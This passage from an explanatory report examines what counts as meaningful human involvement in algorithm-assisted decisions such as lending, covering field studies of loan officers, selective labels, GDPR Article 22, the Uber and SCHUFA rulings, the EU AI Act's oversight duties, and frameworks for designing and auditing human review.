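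*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a more recent field experiment by Tian Lu, in which loan officers and an already very accurate algorithm did better together than either did alone. The gains came from a small number of overrides, mostly where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Officers who could see those reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. The bank wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. Officers who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

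*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses did not, on average, improve on the AI's recommendations. The officers interview each applicant for about half an hour after seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the loan amount. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but their losses on the rest outweighed those gains.

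Officers added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the family would support the borrower or why someone was suing the business. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse in the half hour before dinner. These are correlations, but they suggest that officers could add more if the company changed their targets and working hours.

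### Contributions that cost accuracy

Under the working definition, a contribution can be meaningful even if it makes decisions less accurate. People disagree about whether an organisation should want such a contribution.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a person's changes can add errors and still reduce the total harm. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 loan applications, refusing 60 people who would have repaid and granting 40 loans that end in default. A loan officer then grants 90 of the refused applications, and 40 of those loans are repaid while 50 default. There are now 20 wrongful refusals and 90 defaults, so errors have risen to 110 and accuracy has fallen. But if the bank considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a default, the total harm has fallen from 160 to 130.

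That is a good reason to reject accuracy as the measure, but it doesn't prove that the bank needs the officer. If wrongful refusals are worse than defaults, the bank can also set the system to flag fewer people. The officer has to do better than a system that weighs the two errors correctly.

Fairness between groups is harder to reduce to a single measure, and the evidence on whether human involvement improves it is mixed. Schechtman and colleagues cite research in which child-welfare workers reduced racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to risk scores. They also cite judges in Kentucky who overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Referring someone to a human can itself put them at a disadvantage. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out that credit predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little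 data. If a bank withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to its officers, applicants from these groups will more often face a slower decision that depends on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues would rather show officers the prediction with a warning, though they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions.

The argument from dignity does not depend on the officer being right more often than the system. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their case, even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate. The hearing matters because it can change the decision. If the bank provided a hearing but let the system decide, the applicant would be pleading with someone who cannot help. But an officer who can overrule the system will sometimes overturn correct decisions. The bank can reduce these errors by letting officers overrule the system only on the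 basis of a specific fact they have learned, but it can't eliminate them.

Sacrificing accuracy is hardest to justify when the only aim is to have someone answer for the result. Schechtman and colleagues are right that an opaque algorithm with no human involved can leave people unable to contest a decision. But a manager can take responsibility for relying on a well-tested system, and an appeals officer can correct its mistakes. If routine human review instead raises the number of wrongful refusals from 50 to 65, 15 more people are wrongly denied a loan so that a named person is responsible for each decision. Those 15 would have good reason to object, and an organisation that accepts the extra errors should at least know how many there are.

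### The loans nobody made

The bank often cannot know how large it is, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The emergency-room study largely avoided it, because patients the doctors sent home could return to hospital and appear in the data.

The careful officer grants 40 flagged applications and refuses 20 that the system would have granted. If 30 of the 40 borrowers repay and 10 default, the officer has made 30 decisions better and 10 worse, a net gain of 20. The 20 applicants whom only the officer would refuse got no loan, so the bank can't observe whether they would have repaid. The officer's total net gain is therefore between zero, if all 20 would have repaid, and 40 correct decisions, if all 20 would have defaulted. The 160 flagged applicants whom the officer refused don't affect this comparison,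 because the system would have refused them too, but they matter if the bank wants to know how many of the system's errors the officer missed.

Chen and colleagues' study covers only approved loans, 61% of which the AI had recommended refusing. It therefore contains a lot of evidence about officers who were more generous than the AI, but none about the good customers officers may have turned away.

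A bank can collect some of the missing data on refused applicants by granting a small random sample of the loans its officers would refuse, and accepting that some will default. It could also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though they might have behaved differently on the bank's terms.

Even a complete record of repayments can be misleading if the officer has changed the loan. Suppose the system predicts that an applicant will default on 12,000 euros, and the officer persuades the applicant to borrow 8,000 instead. If the applicant repays, it will appear from the bank's records that the system was wrong and the officer predicted better. But the system may have been right about the larger loan, and the officer's contribution was to reduce it.

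## What law and regulators accept as meaningful human involvement

Most legal tests of human involvement are meant to establish whether a person or a computer made the decision about a particular applicant, since the applicant's rights depend on which it was. The tests therefore don't measure whether the person improved the results. A loan officer can count as meaningfully involved while making a bank's decisions less accurate, or can make them more accurate without counting as meaningfully involved.

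### What depends on the answer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's refusal of a loan can be such a decision. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the only three situations in which an organisation may take these decisions by machine: a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

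If a person was meaningfully involved, Article 22 doesn't apply and the bank needs none of these exceptions. The bank therefore has a reason to overstate the officer's role.

The United Kingdom changed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. British organisations can take such decisions more freely than European ones, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must provide safeguards for the person affected. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

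California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it, in significant matters such as jobs, housing and lending. From January 2027, businesses that use it this way must tell people in advance and in many cases let them opt out. (Federal law governs much of the data that banks hold about their customers, so an ordinary loan may fall outside these rules.)

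Under European and British rules, a decision doesn't count as automated if a person takes part before it is made. A person who reopens a decision on request provides a remedy, but doesn't change how the original decision is classified. An automated refusal issued in April still counts as automated even if an appeals officer carefully corrects it in May.

### What the reviewer must know, do and be able to change

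European data protection authorities explained Article 22 in guidelines that they last revised in 2018. An organisation can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. California wrote a similar idea into the regulation itself. There, human involvement requires a decision-maker who

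- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between two cases. Either a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or the person directly applies the system's result without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate.

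The officer who follows every flag fits the second description. The coin-tosser doesn't fit either description very well, because this officer has authority and changes about 500 answers but never considers whether any of them was appropriate. California's wording excludes the coin-tosser more clearly, because tossing a coin isn't analysis. The European guidelines also exclude the coin-tosser, who ignores the relevant data. All of these tests would probably accept the careful officer, even on the 940 files where the officer agrees with the system.

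The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed account of what reviewers need. It published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), in March 2025 and a final version that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version as a set of requirements. But the authority calls it practical help for organisations in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), and warned in the draft that the document was "not a checklist".

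Under the draft, reviewers must consider all relevant data, which can include facts that the algorithm never processed. A fraud system might flag an exceptionally high amount that a person would recognise as a misplaced comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the applicant's address is kept secret for their protection. The authority thinks a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether such facts matter. The European guidelines, as quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), likewise treat a decision as human if the person who takes it also considers other factors.

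Neither text makes it entirely clear whether a reviewer must use additional information or only be free to look for it. The second reading is more sensible. If a payslip confirms the income on the screen, it gives the loan officer no reason to depart from the flag, but checking it was still part of judging the file.

The knowledge a reviewer needs is more debatable. The Dutch draft calls for at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results, because a reviewer without it would have to repeat the whole assessment to weigh the output. A loan officer could manage with less if they knew what the flag predicts and for whom it is often wrong. The authority includes this more useful knowledge in its training suggestions, asking whether reviewers know how often the algorithm makes mistakes and can recognise when an output is probably wrong. California requires only that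 reviewers know how to interpret and use the output.

For specialised work such as medicine, the Dutch authority suggests a team in which some members understand the decision and others understand the algorithm. This solves the problem only if they talk to each other. Otherwise, the team has the same gap as the one between a vendor who knows about the missing self-employed applicants and an officer who is responsible for refusing them.

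The power to *change* the result has to exist in practice as well as on paper. In one of the authority's examples, a manager sees that a monitoring system has attached a warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct the mistake. The draft also describes Polish employment offices where staff could correct an algorithm's results but rarely did. They were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that they would have to explain themselves.

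None of these tests sets a minimum reading time or override rate. The Dutch draft expressly declines to name an ideal amount of time because the right amount depends on the decision. This lets the tests apply to very different kinds of work, but a bank that allows 90 seconds per file can't tell from the text whether that is enough.

### Uber's reviewers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for decisions it found were made without any human involvement. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also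 covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The company denies it ever automated permanent deactivations and says its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

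The fine shows how expensive a purely automated process can become, but the decision doesn't settle how much human review would have been enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The appeal could be more informative if the court accepts that Uber's staff reviewed some of the deactivations, since it would then have to decide whether those reviews counted.

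In an earlier, more borderline dispute, four drivers argued that software had decided to deactivate their Uber accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that the software only raised a suspicion. Uber's risk team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before they deactivated an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that internal protocols required the employees to examine facts beyond what the software provided.

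A lower court accepted this defence in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. The court found that Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków team was much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after the first warning and only then decided whether to deactivate the account.

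The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated that someone had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

The court therefore accepted one conversation as sufficient, but not two employees and a written protocol. It was ruling on evidence, and Uber might have won with good records of what its employees had examined and why they agreed, so the ruling doesn't mean that every decision needs an interview. An interview doesn't prove meaningful involvement either, since the interviewer may already have decided. But it lets the person supply facts that the software lacks, and it is much harder to invent afterwards than a claim that somebody looked at the file.

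The same court issued two related rulings that day, one of them against the ride-hailing company Ola. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court largely granted drivers' requests for information about how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability of fraud. The court limited the right to this information to automated decisions under Article 22, so that category can include decisions about who gets the next passenger as well as dismissals.

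### When the score is already the decision

A bank may try to divide the process with a credit agency, which says that it only produces a score, while the bank says that its officers make every decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it her score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 could apply to the agency.

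The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. They reasoned that the person could otherwise be left without an explanation of the score. The agency could refuse to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

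The judgment doesn't define "strongly". According to the German court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the facts were close to those of the follower. If an officer grants 40 of 200 flagged applications for good reasons, the vendor can argue more convincingly that its flag is only advice. The vendor's legal position may thus depend on the conduct of officers it doesn't employ and can't watch.

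The match rate between the bank's decisions and the score is a poor measure of whether the bank draws "strongly" on the score. Douer and Meyer's responsibility share is a poor measure too, because neither can distinguish officers who copy the score from officers who independently agree with it. Showing that the bank draws on the score would require knowing what the officers decide without it.

A similar question arises when software only selects people for investigation. The Dutch tax service uses automated instruments to select tax returns and benefit applications, and at the government's request the data protection authority gave advice on them in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) records that a member of parliament then asked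 whether the SCHUFA judgment was stricter than this advice. Selection mainly takes up some of the taxpayer's time if the inspector examines the return with an open mind, but it largely determines the decision if the inspector assumes that the software must have found something.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was not satisfied that the inspectors' work always met the standard. According to a summary by the Belastingdienst, the tax service, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the service could not yet demonstrate that it did. The authority asked for a plan to test the instruments by 1 December 2025. As in the Amsterdam case, the service had to be able to prove that people had judged the cases.

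### One applicant at a time

Employers often told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates by hand. The ICO found that in practice many were making solely automated decisions.

In an example from the ICO, a system marks each candidate red, amber or green and also shows a manager the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

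The test therefore applies to each candidate, not to the process as a whole. A successful candidate may receive a human decision while a rejected one receives an automated decision, even when the same manager handles both. Rejected candidates have the most reason to want a careful reading but are the least likely to get one. In a survey cited by the ICO, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and human-resources professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

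A bank officer may catch more errors by carefully reviewing 100 well-chosen files than by hurriedly signing all 1,000. But by the ICO's reasoning, the other 900 applicants would get solely automated decisions. Whoever selects the files influences which applicants get a human review, but doesn't judge the cases of the rest.

British law gives the bank a reasonable alternative, which is to openly treat the 900 decisions as automated and provide the safeguards. That seems better for applicants than having someone hurriedly sign all 900 and calling this meaningful involvement, because the bank would then be tempted to withhold the right to contest. Under the EU's rule, the bank would also need one of the three exceptions.

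Hiring managers and psychologists often help design a scoring model, for instance by deciding how much weight to give resourcefulness. The ICO says this alone is not meaningful involvement in the scores or recommendations, because the design happens long before any decision about a person and cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, accept designers' reasons as a basis for meaningful human control. Designers' choices do affect individuals. If designers reduce the weight given to past unemployment, some applicants will get loans they would otherwise have been refused, although nobody could have named those applicants in advance.

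The ICO's argument depends on the word "directly". Designers can decide how the system should treat a kind of case, but they can't notice a mistake in a particular applicant's record or listen to an explanation they hadn't foreseen. The legal test protects the applicant's interest in this individual attention, while the philosophical account is about whether people control the process and can answer for it. A well-designed process may therefore follow the bank's reasons very well even though each refusal is still solely automated.

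A harder case between the two is an employer that requires its drivers to have a driving licence and lets software reject applicants without one. Arguably, the employer made the decision when it set the rule, and the software only applies it. The ICO acknowledges that employers may use algorithms to filter by predetermined and specific criteria, but doesn't explain how far this changes its view.

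### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Its purpose, unlike that of Article 22 of the GDPR, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk.

The overseer must be in a position to

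- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 also requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

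Article 14 requires overseers to know more than most of the other tests do, and it is the only one of these statutory tests that names automation bias. But it concerns what overseers are able to do. A bank could meet much of Article 14 by giving the follower an excellent screen, a course on automation bias and a stop button, even if the follower kept signing whatever the system recommended. The resulting refusals would still be solely automated under the GDPR.

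Conversely, if an officer judges every application carefully but the vendor has provided no way to detect system malfunctions, the decisions may be human ones, but the system may still breach the AI Act.

These duties were due to apply to systems like the bank's in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

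### Decisions that AI shapes and a person signs

An applicant may lose protection once a reviewer counts as meaningfully involved. In the case of the driver whom Uber interviewed, the court found no automated decision and rejected the request for information about one, even though the software's suspicion of fraud had started the process.

Metikoš criticises this result, arguing that people have an interest in knowing how an algorithm worked even when it only assisted, and that they can't easily contest a decision whose grounds they don't understand. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information without finding that the decision was fully automated. In 2023, he also pointed out that the draft AI Act contained no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act provides one for many decisions based on high-risk systems.

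An earlier draft of California's regulations also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the final version does not. An officer who reads the file and considers the flag probably satisfies the definition of human involvement even if the flag heavily influences the decision, in which case the applicant has no right to opt out.

Huq looks for a remedy in English public law. In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but it had little time to select pupils for them and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to introduce comprehensive schools, as the previous council had agreed to do.

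Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary had put the right question to himself and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, a more demanding standard than whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The secretary also had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help. The judgment is the source of the *Tameside duty*, a public authority's duty to inform itself adequately before it decides.

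Huq argues that an authority which relies on AI must sometimes inquire into the system as well as the case. He reasons as follows:

1. An authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a rational decision.
2. What it needs depends on the power it is using and the circumstances.
3. If an AI recommendation materially influences the decision, its value depends on the system's design, training data and testing.
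4. Information about whether the system is suitable and reliable may therefore be central to the decision, and more so the more the authority relies on it.

Suppose a council decides who gets hardship loans with the help of a tool that warns when an applicant is likely to default, and the tool's training data included hardly any self-employed people. An official reads every file carefully and refuses a self-employed applicant, partly because of the warning. The safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply. On Huq's argument, the applicant could still object that the council never established whether the tool works for self-employed people.

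Courts apply the duty cautiously. In a 2014 judgment, the court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate, and that a judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A judge won't intervene merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that courts can keep the standard, because heavy reliance on a system already increases what a rational authority has to know.

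His reply is plausible, but a claimant would face a practical difficulty because the authority holds most of the evidence about the system, and an applicant may not even know that an AI recommendation influenced the official. The duty also belongs to public law, so customers of a private bank would normally have to look for protection elsewhere.

The *Tameside* duty is also not a test of what the individual official contributed. A council that has thoroughly tested its system may satisfy it even if the official approves every recommendation unread. The safeguards for solely automated decisions should then apply. Those safeguards mainly concern the person's involvement, while *Tameside* mainly concerns the quality of the information, so the two partly complement each other. Huq's proposal would fill part of the gap for public decisions if courts accept it.

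### Human control in the weapons debate

States have adopted less precise wording for weapons. The 2023 report of a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons lists limits on targets and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, along with training for users. A draft text from the group's 2025 talks calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not specify how much control each context requires. Much of what the 2023 report lists takes effect before anyone uses the weapon. A loan officer whose only involvement was setting similar limits in advance would fail the ICO's test.

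The United States and China discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its published account, China said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December 2026. "Involved" is a weaker requirement than "under human control", since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved. Neither phrase specifies what the person must know or be able to change.

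### The tests and the four questions

None of the legal tests for lending and other civilian decisions requires the human to decide better than the system. The tests differ in how far they address the four questions that any account of a human's role must answer. The Dutch row describes guidance, and the last row includes Huq's proposed extension of the duty.

| Test | Does the person make a causal difference? | Does the outcome follow human reasons? | Does the person understand enough? | Can they intervene, and will they? |
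|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR and guidelines | Must have actual influence on the result | Must consider all relevant data | Must be competent to change the decision | Needs authority; a token gesture fails |
| SCHUFA judgment | Depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested directly |
| Dutch guidance | Must be able to influence the outcome | Needs room for facts the algorithm lacks | General grasp of the algorithm and its errors | Needs authority that works in practice |
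| UK rules and ICO | Must have real influence before the decision takes effect | Must consider whether the output is appropriate | Must be competent to alter the decision | Needs authority and discretion, and must consider each case |
| California | Must be able to make or change the decision | Must analyse the output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Needs authority to act on the analysis |
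| Article 14 of the AI Act | Not required in each case | Oversight must aim to reduce risks to people | Capacities, limits, output and automation bias | Must be able to override or stop; actual use not tested |
| *Tameside* duty | Not tested | Authority must answer the right legal question | Authority must have enough information, including about the system | Not tested |

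## Designing and auditing a real decision process

The law lets the bank decide how many minutes a loan officer gets per file and how many of the system's errors the officer has to catch. Once the bank has settled such details, it can test whether the officer works as planned.

### Four properties to design for

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. Its two example cases are a self-driving car and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

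Designers first have to define a *moral operational design domain*, the situations in which people should use the system, and then keep the system within it. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask what a system ought to do, since people can use a hammer as a weapon but shouldn't. They recommend interviews and workshops to find out which values matter, and technical limits where possible, like those that stop pilots from steering an aircraft outside its safe range. A bank might restrict its loan-default warning to small loans for salaried applicants and forbid it to count parental leave as unemployment. Software can enforce the limit on loan size, but a person has to decide what to do with an applicant who has both a salary and a business.

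People and AI systems also need *compatible representations* of the task and of each other's abilities. A crash becomes likely if the driver thinks the car is steering and the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the model may each use a different definition of "teamwork". Loan officers would need to know that the AI system's flag predicts three missed payments, and the designers would need to allow for the officers' limits, for instance by not sending them 100 flags in the last hour of the day.

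The third property is that people have enough *ability and authority* to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An officer who may overrule any flag but has only 90 seconds to read the file has more authority than ability. The bank can fix this by allowing more time or making the officer responsible for less.

Finally, the process must have *explicit links* between what the system does and people who know they are responsible for it. Anyone who makes a morally important choice about the system should know at the time that it is morally important. If something goes wrong, others should be able to find the choices that led to it. For example, before a risk manager lowers the threshold for a flag, the bank could show them how many more applicants it would refuse, and then have them sign for the change. The bank would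 record the threshold, the model version and the manager's name with each refusal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want outsiders to be able to inspect the links.

They developed these properties through discussion among researchers from several fields and did not test whether systems that have them work better. In their view, a system that completely lacks one of the four is not under meaningful human control, and one that has all four may still not be. They offer no metrics for how much of each is enough. A bank can therefore use the properties to find gaps, but not to certify that it has closed them.

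### Mapping who has control

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) starts from the people and organisations around a system. It condenses literature on weapons, automated driving and healthcare into nine principles. One of them, building in a backup in case something fails, was not part of the original theory.

To apply the framework, a bank would work through five steps:

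1. List the parts of the system, from the software and the officer to the vendor, the regulator and the public.
2. Work out how those closest to the decision control it, and how they can improve.
3. Do the same for those further away, such as designers and regulators.
4. Trace the chain of control, and check that the people in it have the knowledge and ability to act.
5. Work out which human reasons the system should respond to, and whether it does.

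The bank would then look beyond the officer, for example to the manager who set the pace of 90 seconds per file. Calvert also expects users to gain control through experience. That is plausible for drivers, who see at once what the car does, but less so for loan officers, who get little feedback.

Calvert concedes that the framework captures tracking less well than tracing, because the relevant reasons have to be defined and validated separately for each system.

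*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. In the loan office, an officer who corrects a flag provides real-time oversight. An analyst who notices rising refusals in one district and has the model retrained provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties provides the third layer. In every layer, people monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene.

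Their account of monitoring helps to diagnose failures, each of which needs a different repair. An officer may miss a typing error because the payslip isn't in the file, because it is hidden on the fourth screen, or because they misread it. An officer who notices the error may still lack the authority to correct it, or a button for doing so.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting all this, which they tried out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people had overlapping oversight duties, so each might leave the work to the other. But they define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, which a completed template doesn't measure.

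| Framework | What an auditor can verify with it | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Whether limits exist in writing and in software, and whether a result leads back to named people | How much of each property is enough |
| Calvert | Who can influence the system, and whether they have the knowledge and means to do so | Whether decisions respond to the right reasons |
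| Gaube and colleagues | Whether roles, warning signals and ways to intervene exist and fit together | Whether the oversight reduces harm |

### Time, training and the design of the job

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, offers more practical advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends measures for organisations, system designers and the people who do the checking. Faas and colleagues, who held the workshops on overseeing an AI grading system, add advice on interfaces and job design. Some of these measures have much better support than others.

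| Measure | In the loan office | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to open the documents | Research on automation bias in aviation, which gives no minimum for other work |
| Training | Practice on flags that were wrong | Research on process control, where exposure to failures reduced automation bias |
| Authority | No penalty for a reasoned override | Cases where staff feared consequences, but no controlled comparison |
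| Information | Documents, confidence scores and explanations | Experiments with mixed results |
| Workload | A manageable set of files and a clear end point | The experience of twelve graders, and general research on work |
| Job design | Varied cases, a clear role, contact with colleagues | The same twelve graders, and general research on work |

The evidence that oversight fails is stronger than the evidence for most of the remedies. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, which is reasonable if the organisation using them tests each explanation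 on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

The EDPS's advice on stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours is sensible, but it rests on judgement. The EDPS gives the vivid example of content moderators who have seconds to assess disturbing material. It cites no comparison of error rates under good and bad working conditions.

Performance targets can undo all the other measures. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. Better training would not have helped much, because staff were doing what their managers rewarded.

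The workshops of Faas and colleagues show how easily an interface can steer people away from overseeing an AI. All twelve participants had graded exams before, and one said the layout had made them revert to old grading habits. Some felt useless, bored or lazy. Another participant focused on answers with full marks, where the only possible correction was to deduct points, and felt bad about harming students.

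In a second session, the groups designed their own interfaces on paper. All added ways to sort or group the answers so that the overseer could concentrate on borderline or unusual ones. Two groups removed the button for accepting each test because it encouraged people to regrade everything, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and arrived at twelve points, which they present as considerations for designers rather than rules because one may conflict with another. For example, showing overseers how their work affects people can give it meaning, but can also overload them.

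Nobody built these interfaces or counted the errors people caught with them. The workshops are therefore evidence of how people experience oversight, but not of which design makes it more accurate.

In a bank, removing the accept button would also let the AI's recommendations take effect without an officer's approval unless an officer intervened. This would have legal consequences for applicants whose files nobody opens.

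### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether an organisation meets duties such as those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether overseers have heard about automation bias, whether they have been trained, and whether there is a stop button. The auditor could instead run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a while, and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs.

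Checklists take little effort, but a bank could tick every box even if its officers follow every flag the AI raises. Experiments measure human contribution more directly, but they require people who know how to run them, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. A bank might need a new test after every software update or whenever several officers leave.

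Both methods lack agreed standards. Nobody has defined how well an overseer must understand a system's limits, and the various definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend it afterwards as the best one possible. This uncertainty is particularly hard on small businesses without a compliance department.

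They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. But the checklist would give the follower's bank a clear but wrong answer. It seems better to use the checklist to find missing basics with little effort, and then to run at least a small experiment even if nothing is missing. The bank should write down the pass mark beforehand so that it can't adjust the standard to fit the result.

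### Auditing one loan officer

Suppose the bank audits an officer who has decided 1,000 applications, 200 of them flagged. The auditor first *maps the officer's causal role*, using test files to try every choice the screen offers and following each one until a letter would go out. The auditor also leaves one file unanswered. If a letter is ready the next morning anyway, the officer is a switch, whatever the job description says. The map should also include whoever sets the threshold, the pace and the options on the screen.

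To *test tracking*, the auditor again uses 40 pairs of flagged files in which only one applicant has a new permanent job, and adds 40 pairs that differ only in the street name. The officer sees the two versions weeks apart, mixed in with other work. Suppose the officer decides both files correctly in 30 of the job pairs and changes the answer in two of the street pairs. The officer's decisions clearly respond to the job. But the job appears on the summary page, so the result doesn't show whether the officer would notice a fact found only in an attached document.

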